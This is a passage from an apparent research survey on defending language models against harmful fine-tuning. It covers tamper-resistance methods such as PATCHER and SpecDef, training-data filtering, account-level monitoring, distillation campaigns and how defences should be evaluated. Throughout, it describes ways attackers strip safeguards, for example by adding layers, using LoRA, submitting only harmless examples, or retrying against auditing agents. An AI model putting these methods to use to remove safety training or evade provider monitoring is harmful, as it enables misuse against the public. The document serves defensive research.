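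| Change to the attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| General instructions in place of maths problems | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Higher learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Different optimiser | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Different training objective | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| LoRA, original learning rate | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| LoRA, higher learning rate | 67.5% | 61.0% |

PATCHER kept some advantage in each of these cases but lost most of the improvement it showed in the main experiment. The paper acknowledges the weakness at higher learning rates and suggests simulating a wider range of attacks. This might help, but the defender would still have to guess the range.

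PATCHER still outperformed the other methods when attackers trained for longer on the same small dataset. But it became less effective as the attack dataset grew, and it was tested against attacks with far fewer harmful examples than the 9,000 that Zloczower and colleagues used. Their study did not include PATCHER, so its resistance to that larger attack is unclear.

### Slowing training down, and the cost of speeding it up again

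*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines what a defender can prove about tamper resistance, which it treats as a way to increase the number of steps that harmful training needs.

Training slows down when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Take a model with two weights, u and v, and the loss

$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12\,(c\,u^2+v^2)$$

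Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies u by 1 − ηc and v by 1 − η at each step. If c = 1, a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. If c is a million, any learning rate above 0.000002 makes u grow without limit. At a rate of 0.000001, u reaches zero in one step, but v takes about 693,000 steps to halve.

A similar constraint applies to language models, which have billions of weights. Rosati and colleagues proved that the maximum curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the surrounding layers. A defender can therefore increase the curvature by increasing singular values.

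Their method, SpecDef, does this without changing the model's answers. It writes a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, and multiplies the largest ones by a factor α to get Σ̃. It then replaces W with two layers:

$$W'=U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad C=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}$$

Applying W′ and then C gives CW′ = UΣVᵀ = W, so the model's outputs stay the same, apart from rounding. Modifying ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds.

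Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from which another method had removed knowledge of hazardous biology. They applied SpecDef to five layers, then tried to train the knowledge back in. With α = 10,000, training failed within about ten steps at all five learning rates, and the model's general language ability deteriorated sharply. When they instead trained the model to answer harmful requests, some runs still succeeded at α = 10,000, and only α = 1,000,000 stopped all of them. Before any attack, the modified models scored within about one percentage point of the originals on general tests.

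SpecDef has an obvious drawback, which is that it slows all training, including training for harmless purposes.

It also offers little protection against someone who knows about it. Rosati and colleagues first proved that, under standard assumptions, a defender can increase the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. They then considered a model with n layers whose largest singular value is M. By adding at most (k − 1)n layers, an attacker can reduce that value to

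$$M^{1/k}$$

without changing the model's answers. If M is a million, k = 2 brings it down to 1,000, k = 3 to 100 and k = 6 to 10. The attacker's model grows in proportion to k, while the defender's obstacle shrinks to its k-th root. Multiplying α by a thousand therefore adds only a fixed amount to the attacker's cost.

Experiments confirmed this. SpecDef modified nearly every layer of a small model with 360 million parameters. Restoring normal training then required increasing the model's size fourfold when α was 100,000 and tenfold when it was 10 million. With the larger α, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

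Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety from security. SpecDef can stop people from removing a model's refusals by accident, and it can deter attackers with little skill or computing power, but not a state that wants to develop weapons. Their limit applies to defences that work only by slowing training through curvature, not to a model that lacks the knowledge an attacker wants, because faster training cannot supply that knowledge.

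### What carries over to a hosted service

A customer of a fine-tuning service cannot add layers to the model or change the training code, so they cannot use the attack that defeats SpecDef. But SpecDef would also stop honest customers from training the model, so it isn't useful there. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later methods could slow training only on particular kinds of data. Such a method would be more valuable for a hosted service than for open weights, because customers could not undo it by adding layers.

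The results on continued training apply more directly to hosted services. Zloczower and colleagues used LoRA, as those services usually do, and varied only the learning rate and the length of training. Microsoft's customers can adjust both, and they can fine-tune a tuned model again. However, a provider can limit the total amount of training across a customer's successive jobs. It could attack its own base model, measure how much training it takes for harmfulness to rise, and set the limit below that amount. That limit may be too low for honest customers, because harmfulness often rose within the first epoch and they may need several.

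A provider's data filter would also catch many of the 9,000 openly harmful examples in that attack. The model would then only have to resist the examples that got through, which is closer to the conditions under which PATCHER did best. But PATCHER's large gains were against attacks that adjusted all the weights. It made little difference with LoRA, the typical case for a hosted service, because both models in the comparison stayed safe at the original learning rate and mostly failed at the higher one.

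None of this addresses the attack by Davies and colleagues. All four templates rely on openly harmful questions and answers, or on safe answers to harmful questions. The attack uses only harmless examples, so training on them need not lower L_h, and the model can keep refusing harmful requests.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

There is a general argument that fine-tuning cannot bring out what a model never learned. Suppose F is a dangerous fact that the attacker doesn't know, D is the developer's filtered training data, and U is the customer's upload. The tuned model depends only on D, U and random numbers unrelated to F. The data processing inequality then gives

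$$I(F;\text{tuned model})\le I(F;D,U)$$

where I is the mutual information, a measure in bits of how much one thing reveals about another. If D and U together reveal nothing about F, the right-hand side is zero, and no fine-tuning attack can extract F from the model. This includes the attack by Davies and colleagues, because a model cannot reliably pick the right one of four answers without information about which is right. For facts that meet the condition, omission is therefore a fundamental defence.

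The condition is very strict. A filter must find every relevant document among billions. Most such filters are pointwise checks and make the usual errors. If 100,000 documents contain dangerous material and the filter catches 99% of them, 1,000 remain. D also reveals F if a capable model could work it out from harmless textbooks and papers. A stricter filter would remove more of these, but also science that honest customers need.

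In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the approach by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They reported that the models substantially resisted fine-tuning with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times better than defences added after the original training. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

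Rosati and colleagues trained the model with the strong filter, along with several others, to answer WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They counted the training steps until accuracy passed 60%. The table shows some of their results. ELM is a method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Steps to 60%, lower learning rate | Steps to 60%, three times that rate |
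|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |
| Llama with ELM | 20.4% | 23 | 20 |
| Llama with RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 | 33 |
| Llama with TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 40.8% | not reached in 510 | 126 |

The filtered model resisted longer than the nine other earlier defences in the comparison at both these learning rates. ELM lowered the initial accuracy much further, to below the 25% expected from guessing, but training restored the knowledge almost as quickly as it improved the undefended model. This suggests that ELM had mostly hidden the knowledge, whereas the filtered model had to learn it.

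But 126 steps is a short training run, and this result makes the filtered model look much less robust than the original study does. The two studies measured resistance differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The filtered model also has a different base from the Llama models, which may account for part of its advantage. It started at 40.8% accuracy, so it could already answer, or guess from the wording, many questions on the subject that the filter was meant to remove.

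### Knowledge that arrives later

An attacker can upload the knowledge a model lacks, but in a hosted service this gives the provider a better chance of noticing. A customer who wants to bring out what a model already knows can use harmless examples, as Davies and colleagues showed, but one who has to teach it the details of a biological weapon must include those details in the upload. Pointwise checks are best at detecting documents of this kind. Omitting dangerous knowledge from the model and using ordinary data filters therefore work better together than either does alone.

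A model can also get the knowledge after training, from a prompt or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt. A customer with the right documents could ask a fine-tuned model to explain them, combine them or find the mistake in a failed procedure. The model's original lack of knowledge would not prevent this, so the provider would have to rely on its filters on prompts and answers.

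Some misuse, such as writing threats or fraudulent messages, requires only ordinary language skills rather than rare knowledge. A developer can't remove those skills without making the model useless.

### Skills with harmless uses

Hacking is a harder case than biology, because it depends so much on general programming ability. In October 2026, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced that it had deliberately limited the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks and security from the training data and from its reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept the material for general coding. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

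To test the effect, the company compared the model with a similar unfiltered version. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the filtered one 81.0%. The released, filtered model thus failed twice as often but still succeeded on about four tasks in five.

Its predecessor had scored 33%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The score rose by 48 percentage points from one model to the next, and would have risen by 57.5 without the filtering. Removing the cyber material therefore left about five sixths of the improvement, probably because the same training made the model better at programming in general. Finding a vulnerability requires reading unfamiliar code, working out how it behaves and testing guesses, as does fixing ordinary bugs.

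Moonshot's filtering was also less thorough than that in *Deep Ignorance*. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material from mid-training, a stage between the original training and the final adjustments, and from reinforcement learning. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original training therefore probably remained. Filtering from the start might reduce hacking ability more, at a much higher cost.

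The comparison measured the two versions' performance after Moonshot finished training them, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would be needed to restore the missing 9.5 points. Moonshot said it would publish the weights by 4 November 2026, and anyone with enough computing power could then try this fine-tuning.

A hosted service could at least inspect the data a customer uploads for this purpose. But examples that teach a model to find vulnerabilities look much the same whether they come from an attacker or from a company securing its own software. Unlike instructions for a biological weapon, they would not stand out in a data filter, and a provider that rejected them all would turn away the customers who use them for defence.

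## Limiting who may fine-tune and watching accounts over time

Besides examining the dataset and the model, a provider can look at who the customer is, what they want the model for and what they have done before.

### Identity checks and approved uses

An identity check ties an account to a person or organisation, for instance through company registration papers. It deters attackers who fear prosecution and makes bans more effective, because a banned customer needs a new identity to return, not just a new email address. The check does not show whether a particular dataset is harmful.

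Suppose 100,000 customers each want to run one job, and 100 of them are attackers. An identity check turns away 80% of the attackers and 10% of the honest customers. The provider then runs a dataset test that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs. Two attacks get past both checks, compared with ten if the provider had used only the dataset test. But the test now flags 18 attacks and 899 honest jobs, so only 2% of its alarms are real, compared with 8% without the identity check. The provider has also turned away 9,990 honest customers to stop 80 attackers. Students, independent researchers and small firms would probably be overrepresented among those honest customers, because they have fewer documents to show.

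When a provider limits fine-tuning to approved uses, the customer also has to declare a purpose. The provider can then compare the dataset with that purpose, a reference point that statistical tests on datasets otherwise lack. A customer approved to sort invoices has no obvious reason to upload material about toxins, even as text to translate. But an attacker can claim to be a content moderator, so the provider would also need evidence of the purpose, such as a contract with the platform that needs the moderation.

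Some companies already give verified customers wider access to finished models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets verified organisations use certain Claude models for legitimate security work. A similar programme for fine-tuning could let a security firm train on examples of software vulnerabilities that the provider would reject from other customers.

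But approval takes time. In *Allowlist request*, a June 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a real-time interview program after trying everything that better prompts could do. In testimony to the US Senate in April 2026, Toner (2026) described a general trade-off for AI companies between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to access.

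### Limits on the number of jobs

Without a limit on jobs, an attacker can keep changing a rejected dataset and trying again. Suppose a provider uses Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, which caught 56.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. If an attacker submitted five versions of an attack, and each had that chance of being caught independently of the others, at least one would get through with probability

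$$1-0.562^5\approx 0.94$$

If the provider closed the account at the first alarm, the attacker's chance would stay at about 44%.

That rule would penalise some honest customers. With a false positive rate of 1%, a company that runs 50 jobs has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and companies often run many jobs to compare settings. A provider could instead pause the account until a person has reviewed the job, though this would cause some delay.

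A limit on the number of fine-tuning jobs can help a statistical test detect an attack, even though the limit produces no evidence by itself. If the limit forces an attacker to put the whole attack into one dataset instead of spreading it across ten, that dataset contains more evidence for the test to detect.

### Records that link datasets, models and questions

A record of the whole account lets a provider combine signs that would each be too weak to act on. If the signs e₁ to e_k are independent among attackers and also among honest customers, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the customer is an attacker:

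$$\frac{\Pr(\text{attacker}\mid e_1,\dots,e_k)}{\Pr(\text{honest}\mid e_1,\dots,e_k)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{attacker})}{\Pr(\text{honest})}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\Pr(e_i\mid\text{attacker})}{\Pr(e_i\mid\text{honest})}$$

Suppose again that 1 customer in 1,000 is an attacker. An alarm from the dataset test is 90 times as likely for an attacker as for an honest customer, so it raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 8%. Suppose the account also shares a payment card with a banned account, which is true of 5% of attackers and 0.05% of honest customers. The shared card multiplies the odds by another 100 and raises the probability to 90%. The true figure is lower if the two signs often occur together among honest customers, as they might at a large company with unusual data and one card for many employees.

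The questions a customer asks after fine-tuning add evidence that did not exist when they submitted the job. If a model trained to sort invoices receives hundreds of questions about toxins, a reviewer has reason to look at the account even if each question is harmless. The account's history also brings together the many harmless exchanges over which Davies and colleagues spread their attack. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people or automated monitors could recognise the attack from that history.

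Providers publish little about how they monitor tuned models over time. OpenAI said in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously runs automated safety tests on tuned models and monitors their use, but gave no further details.

When researchers publish a new attack, a provider that has kept old datasets can also search them for it and switch off the affected models. This requires storing customers' training data and questions, which may include medical files or legal correspondence, and protecting them from theft. The provider could keep only summary statistics, but these may leave out the feature that a newly discovered attack changes.

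### The closing of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is shutting down its fine-tuning service in stages, restricting access by customer history. On 7 May 2026, it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

Tuned models work only until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027, along with all models tuned from them. An earlier OpenAI timetable set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano. These base models include every model that OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists as available for fine-tuning, so a model trained on the last possible day will normally run for little more than a week.

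OpenAI's stated reason was falling demand. In an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI does not mention safety or misuse in the quoted passage.

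Until January, the closure still makes fine-tuning attacks harder, because a new attacker would need control of an account with a recent history of fine-tuning. But OpenAI chose the remaining customers based on their activity, which is poor evidence of good intentions, and shut out all honest newcomers.

Some existing customers also object that prompts cannot replace fine-tuning. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote that prompts and document retrieval do not produce a consistent personality. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer worried that money already spent on training would be wasted.

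### What other providers offer

Google is moving in the opposite direction. On 20 November 2026, Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, which normally means that customers no longer need individual approval. The release includes continuous tuning, which lets customers train an already tuned model further.

Microsoft's fine-tuning terms depend on the model. Microsoft gave new customers until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its platform, and let existing customers continue after that. In May 2026, it listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as "gated" general availability, which means customers need approval to use it. In this method, a grader scores the model's answers and training favours those with high scores. According to Sawers, Amazon's Bedrock platform offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude models to business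 customers in May 2026.

Gated access is weak evidence of a safety check. Providers also restrict new services because they are short of computing power or want to fix faults before admitting more customers. A customer who wanted to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite described that service as a gated preview and gave a project name, a region and a short account of the intended use. Those details would help Google manage a trial but would do little to expose an attacker with a plausible story.

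### Detecting distillation across thousands of accounts

AI companies have published much more about detecting distillation across accounts than about detecting fine-tuning attacks that way. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines distillation as training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires the other's knowledge and abilities. Developers often do this with their own models. OpenAI calls distillation adversarial when someone uses a company's model for it without permission.

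OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes the company's defences, some of which act on single requests. OpenAI trains its models not to reveal their hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable as training data, and uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract it. In OpenAI's own tests, one kind of automated attack succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones.

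OpenAI also uses signals from requests and accounts to look for coordinated campaigns. When it confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts and shares identifying signs with other providers, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, and that the pace rose significantly over the summer.

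A campaign in July 2026 shows why OpenAI combines evidence from many accounts. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with a suspicious pattern on 24 and 25 July. That is about four requests per user, too few for any reasonable per-account limit to stop. OpenAI followed related patterns to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had shut down the campaign by 28 July.

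Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a similar case from earlier in the year, involving over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account. The company linked the accounts by their IP addresses, technical details of their requests, payment methods and timing.

These figures show that providers can find very large networks, but they are not detection rates, because nobody knows how many networks the companies missed. The rise over the summer could reflect more attacks, better detection, or banned customers returning under new names.

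It is also easier to link accounts to one another than to a person or company, and the link between accounts in the July campaign was enough to close them. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

In both distillation and the attack by Davies and colleagues, many harmless-looking exchanges can add up to something the provider wants to prevent. But someone who distils a model usually needs a great many answers, and so leaves traces across many accounts. A fine-tuning attacker may need only one account and one job, so the provider would have no network of accounts to find.

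Late detection helps a provider more against a fine-tuning attack than against distillation. The tuned model is still on the provider's machines, so the provider can switch it off and stop further harm. In distillation, a banned attacker can still use the answers they have already collected.

### Higher costs or a stronger guarantee

One view is that account rules only make attacks more expensive. An attacker who loses an account at each alarm needs 2.3 accounts on average (1/0.438) to get one attack past the auditing agent described above. If a convincing false identity cost $1,000, the attack would cost about $2,300, enough to deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group or a state. An attacker could also work for an honest customer or steal that customer's account.

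Experience with other kinds of misuse supports this view. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarises a warning from US agencies about companies that spread their requests over many accounts and resellers and automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes offenders who returned after earlier action against them, and others who used several companies' models, so each company saw only part of their activity.

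The opposing view is that a fundamental defence needs some limit on what the attacker can do, and account rules can supply one. Suppose every tuned model stays within a KL divergence of ε from the base model on every prompt. If an attacker controls m accounts and each account may receive q answers, the probability of getting at least one harmful answer can rise above the base model's by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\,q\,\varepsilon}{2}}$$

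With ε = 0.02, four answers and one account, the limit is 20 percentage points. With 25 accounts, it rises to 100 points and no longer guarantees anything. The limit on the model is of little use unless the provider can also keep one attacker from holding many accounts. Four answers are also far too few for a paying customer. A smaller ε would allow more answers but leave less room for useful fine-tuning.

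A provider that accepts no fine-tuning jobs and hosts no tuned models is fully protected against fine-tuning attacks on its service. OpenAI will be close to that point after 14 January 2027, whatever its reasons, but attackers can still use other providers or open weights.

Account rules can be part of a fundamental defence if the provider can justify its assumption about m. Identity checks make a small m more plausible, but the distillation campaigns show that an assumption of one account per attacker can be far too low. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites an Anthropic report of a single proxy network with 5,380 fraudulent accounts. But those accounts gave access to ordinary chat models, and a provider could demand much stronger proof of identity for fine-tuning, where it has fewer customers and each job already takes time.

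## What evidence would show that a defence is sound

Researchers usually support a defence by reporting the share of attacks it detects or the share of the model's answers that are harmful, and both depend on which attacks they tried. Attacks that the designers already knew provide the weakest evidence. Attacks they had not seen while building the defence are a better test, and attacks by people who know how the defence works are better still. The strongest evidence is a proof whose assumptions the provider can check.

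### Known attacks and held-out attacks

Success against every published attack shows little more than that a defence stops copies of those attacks. This has some value, because many attackers copy. But designers often tune a defence's settings on the same attacks they later use to report results, so those results are probably too favourable.

Held-out attacks, which testers keep back until the defence is finished, remove that bias. If testers draw them at random from a larger collection, the measured success rate is a fair estimate for the rest of the collection, but not for attacks of another kind. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested safeguards meant to protect open models from harmful fine-tuning. Simple, well-known attacks without fine-tuning raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

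A long list of attacks can also have little variety. The designers of TAR, a tamper-resistance method that simulates many attack steps, tested it against 28 attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, the usual method in fine-tuning services, and both got past the defence. Suppose accuracy on hazardous questions stayed at 25% in 26 tests and rose to 65% in the other two. The average would be about 28%, close to guessing, even though an attacker who chose LoRA would succeed every time. Designers should therefore publish the worst result as well as the average.

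### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers learned the importance of adaptive attacks from work on image classifiers, which attackers can fool by changing a picture very slightly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences against such changes, all published at leading machine-learning conferences. They got past all thirteen and found that most added no robustness.

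Most of the designers had tried to test their defences properly. The share of such defences with an adaptive evaluation had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many designers had reused someone else's attack on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper and its code, formed a hypothesis about where the defence might fail, and revised their attack as they learned more. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

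The same has since happened in research on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against malicious prompts. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. Language models did some of the searching for attacks, so testers can automate more of this work than they could in 2020, though Nasr and colleagues still chose a method for each defence themselves.

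These success rates are for prompt attacks, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning attacks. The lesson about testing still applies to fine-tuning, but researchers in that area have been slow to act on it, for example in DR-SFT, Antibody and Surgery.

A successful adaptive attack proves that a defence fails within its threat model, but a failed attack shows only that the testers did not break the defence with the skill, time and computing power they had. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave their attackers a large amount of computing power. They argue that if attackers can break a defence in a day with a cluster of ordinary graphics processors, it lacks the kind of security that encryption offers.

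### Repeating the original tests

A safeguard is durable if changes to the model's weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with much more effort. Qi and colleagues re-examined two safeguards for open models, RepNoise and TAR, which had impressive published results. In those results, a model with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, called it the first method to withstand its designers' rigorous tests.

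Qi and colleagues first reran the attacks with the original code, five times each with different random seeds. For RepNoise, the only change was to shuffle the training data, which the original code had always presented in the same order. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. For TAR, they reran three attacks. The original paper had reported that two of them failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the new runs, each attack raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions above 60% at least once, close to the original model's level. The published figures fell within the range of the new results, so the defences' designers had reported their results accurately but had not repeated the attacks often enough.

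Other small changes to the tests also affected the results. Both defences failed more consistently when Qi and colleagues used a popular training program instead of the designers' own. The first version of TAR scored near the 25% expected from guessing on hazardous biology questions, suggesting that it had lost this knowledge. When the testers put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, accuracy exceeded 45% without any fine-tuning. A later version fixed this but reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions.

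Qi and colleagues also trained the defended models on harmless data. If a model has lost some knowledge, training on unrelated material cannot bring it back. Yet training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers, and training TAR on biology text that it was supposed to remember restored much of the hazardous knowledge. The information had apparently stayed in the models. This is especially worrying for fine-tuning services, because data filters are not meant to reject harmless examples.

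### TamperBench

Separate studies are hard to compare because each uses its own attacks, models and measures. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public toolkit that runs the same tests on any open model. The main experiment covered 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The nine attacks ranged from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate removal of refusals. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, about 7,560 trials in all.

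The search looked for the most harmful model that was still useful:

$$\max_{s}\,h(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u(s)\ge 0.9\,u_0$$

Here s is a combination of attack settings and h is the StrongREJECT harmfulness score. u is the attacked model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and u₀ is its accuracy before the attack. The condition prevents the search from choosing a broken model. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 18%, down from 59%, and would be of little use to an attacker.

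At least one attack on each of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack. In smaller trials with larger models, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93 after an attack, so size alone offers no protection.

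Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models with 8 billion parameters. On two of these models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two other defences cut the Llama models' accuracy to between 7% and 9%, but harmfulness still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average slightly on one model, from 0.85 to 0.79.

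Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They adjusted the settings of two defences to resist it and then searched again for the best attack. Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, neither defence kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any model.

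The weaker attack is closer to what a hosted service faces, so a defence that fails for open weights may still help a hosted service, at least with some models. But TamperBench's deliberate fine-tuning attacks all use some harmful data, so its results do not show how well a defence works when every example is harmless.

### Proofs and their assumptions

A proof covers every attack in a stated class. Nasr and colleagues explain that cryptographers usually call a system secure only if it withstands every attacker with a given amount of computing power. A limit on the tuned model's KL divergence from the base model would give a similar guarantee against any dataset.

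The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true, and some are easier to check than others. A provider knows the number of training steps because it runs the training, but it can't be sure that a KL limit holds on every prompt or that each attacker has only one account.

A proof can also use the wrong definition of safety. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that a formal definition may be too narrow and allow some catastrophic outcomes. For example, a proof that every answer is harmless would not rule out the attack by Davies and colleagues, in which each answer is harmless but the customer still gets harmful help. Testers should therefore also attack defences that have proofs, and concentrate on the proofs' assumptions and definitions.

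### What test results mean for a provider

Most alarms are false when attacks are rare, and the auditing agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* is no exception. With its detection rate of 56.2%, its false positive rate of 1% and 100 attacks among 100,000 jobs, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{100\times0.562}{100\times0.562+99{,}900\times0.01}\approx\frac{56}{56+999}\approx 5\%$$

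Reviewers would have to examine about 19 flagged jobs for each attack they found, and 44 attacks would not be flagged. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06% for half of the flagged jobs to be attacks.

Attackers can also try more than once. If the tries were independent, at least one job in five would get past this agent with probability 0.94. But the 56.2% is an average over eight attacks, and some were much harder to detect than others. Suppose the agent catches half of all attacks 95% of the time and the other half 17.4% of the time, which also averages 56.2%. An attacker who picks one attack at random and submits it five times then gets through at least once with probability

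$$1-\tfrac12\left(0.95^5+0.174^5\right)\approx 0.61$$

An attacker who knows which attacks are hard to detect would almost certainly succeed within five tries. Most attackers would also change a rejected dataset before trying again, and might learn from each rejection. The figure of 0.94 could therefore be too high for a careless attacker and too low for a skilled one.

Measurements on prompt attacks confirm that repeated tries are not independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran the same automated attack several times on an unprotected model, using 100 harmful requests. Results from different runs had a correlation of 0.62, so if the attack failed on a request in one run, it tended to fail on it in the next. At a success rate of 74%, this correlation means that a second run fails on about 72% of the requests on which the first failed, compared with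 26% if the runs were independent.

A perfect test record also has limits. Suppose testers try 300 attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of such a result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This bound holds only for attacks drawn independently from the same population as the 300. If the testers ran 15 attacks 20 times each, they may have little more than 15 independent observations, for which the bound is 18%. Real attackers also search for attacks that work instead of drawing them at random. Even without searching, an attacker with a 1% success rate would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 random tries.

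By the same calculation, a provider would have to test about 300 benign datasets without a false alarm to show that the false positive rate is below 1%, whereas the auditing agent was tested on five.

### Tests a proposed defence should pass

Most of the problems above suggest a test that designers could run before claiming that a defence works.

- **A stated threat model.** Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Designers of a fine-tuning defence could say how many examples, training steps and accounts the attacker may use.
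- **An undefended control.** Testers should run each attack on an undefended copy of the model. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended model is no evidence for the defence.
- **Rising attack budgets.** Testers should keep increasing the attacker's effort and plot the results, with several random seeds at each level. Zloczower and colleagues, who found that harmfulness rose in all 72 of their runs on defended models, cite older advice to check that doubling the effort does not increase the success rate. In a hosted service, the budget includes extra jobs and accounts as well as training steps.
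- **A measured cost to honest users.** This includes false alarms on hundreds of varied datasets and any loss of quality in honest customers' models. A defence that makes every model useless would pass any test of harmfulness.
- **Datasets whose samples all pass individually.** Testers should first confirm that pointwise checks accept every training example, and then see whether the defence stops the attack. The tests should include the attack by Davies and colleagues.
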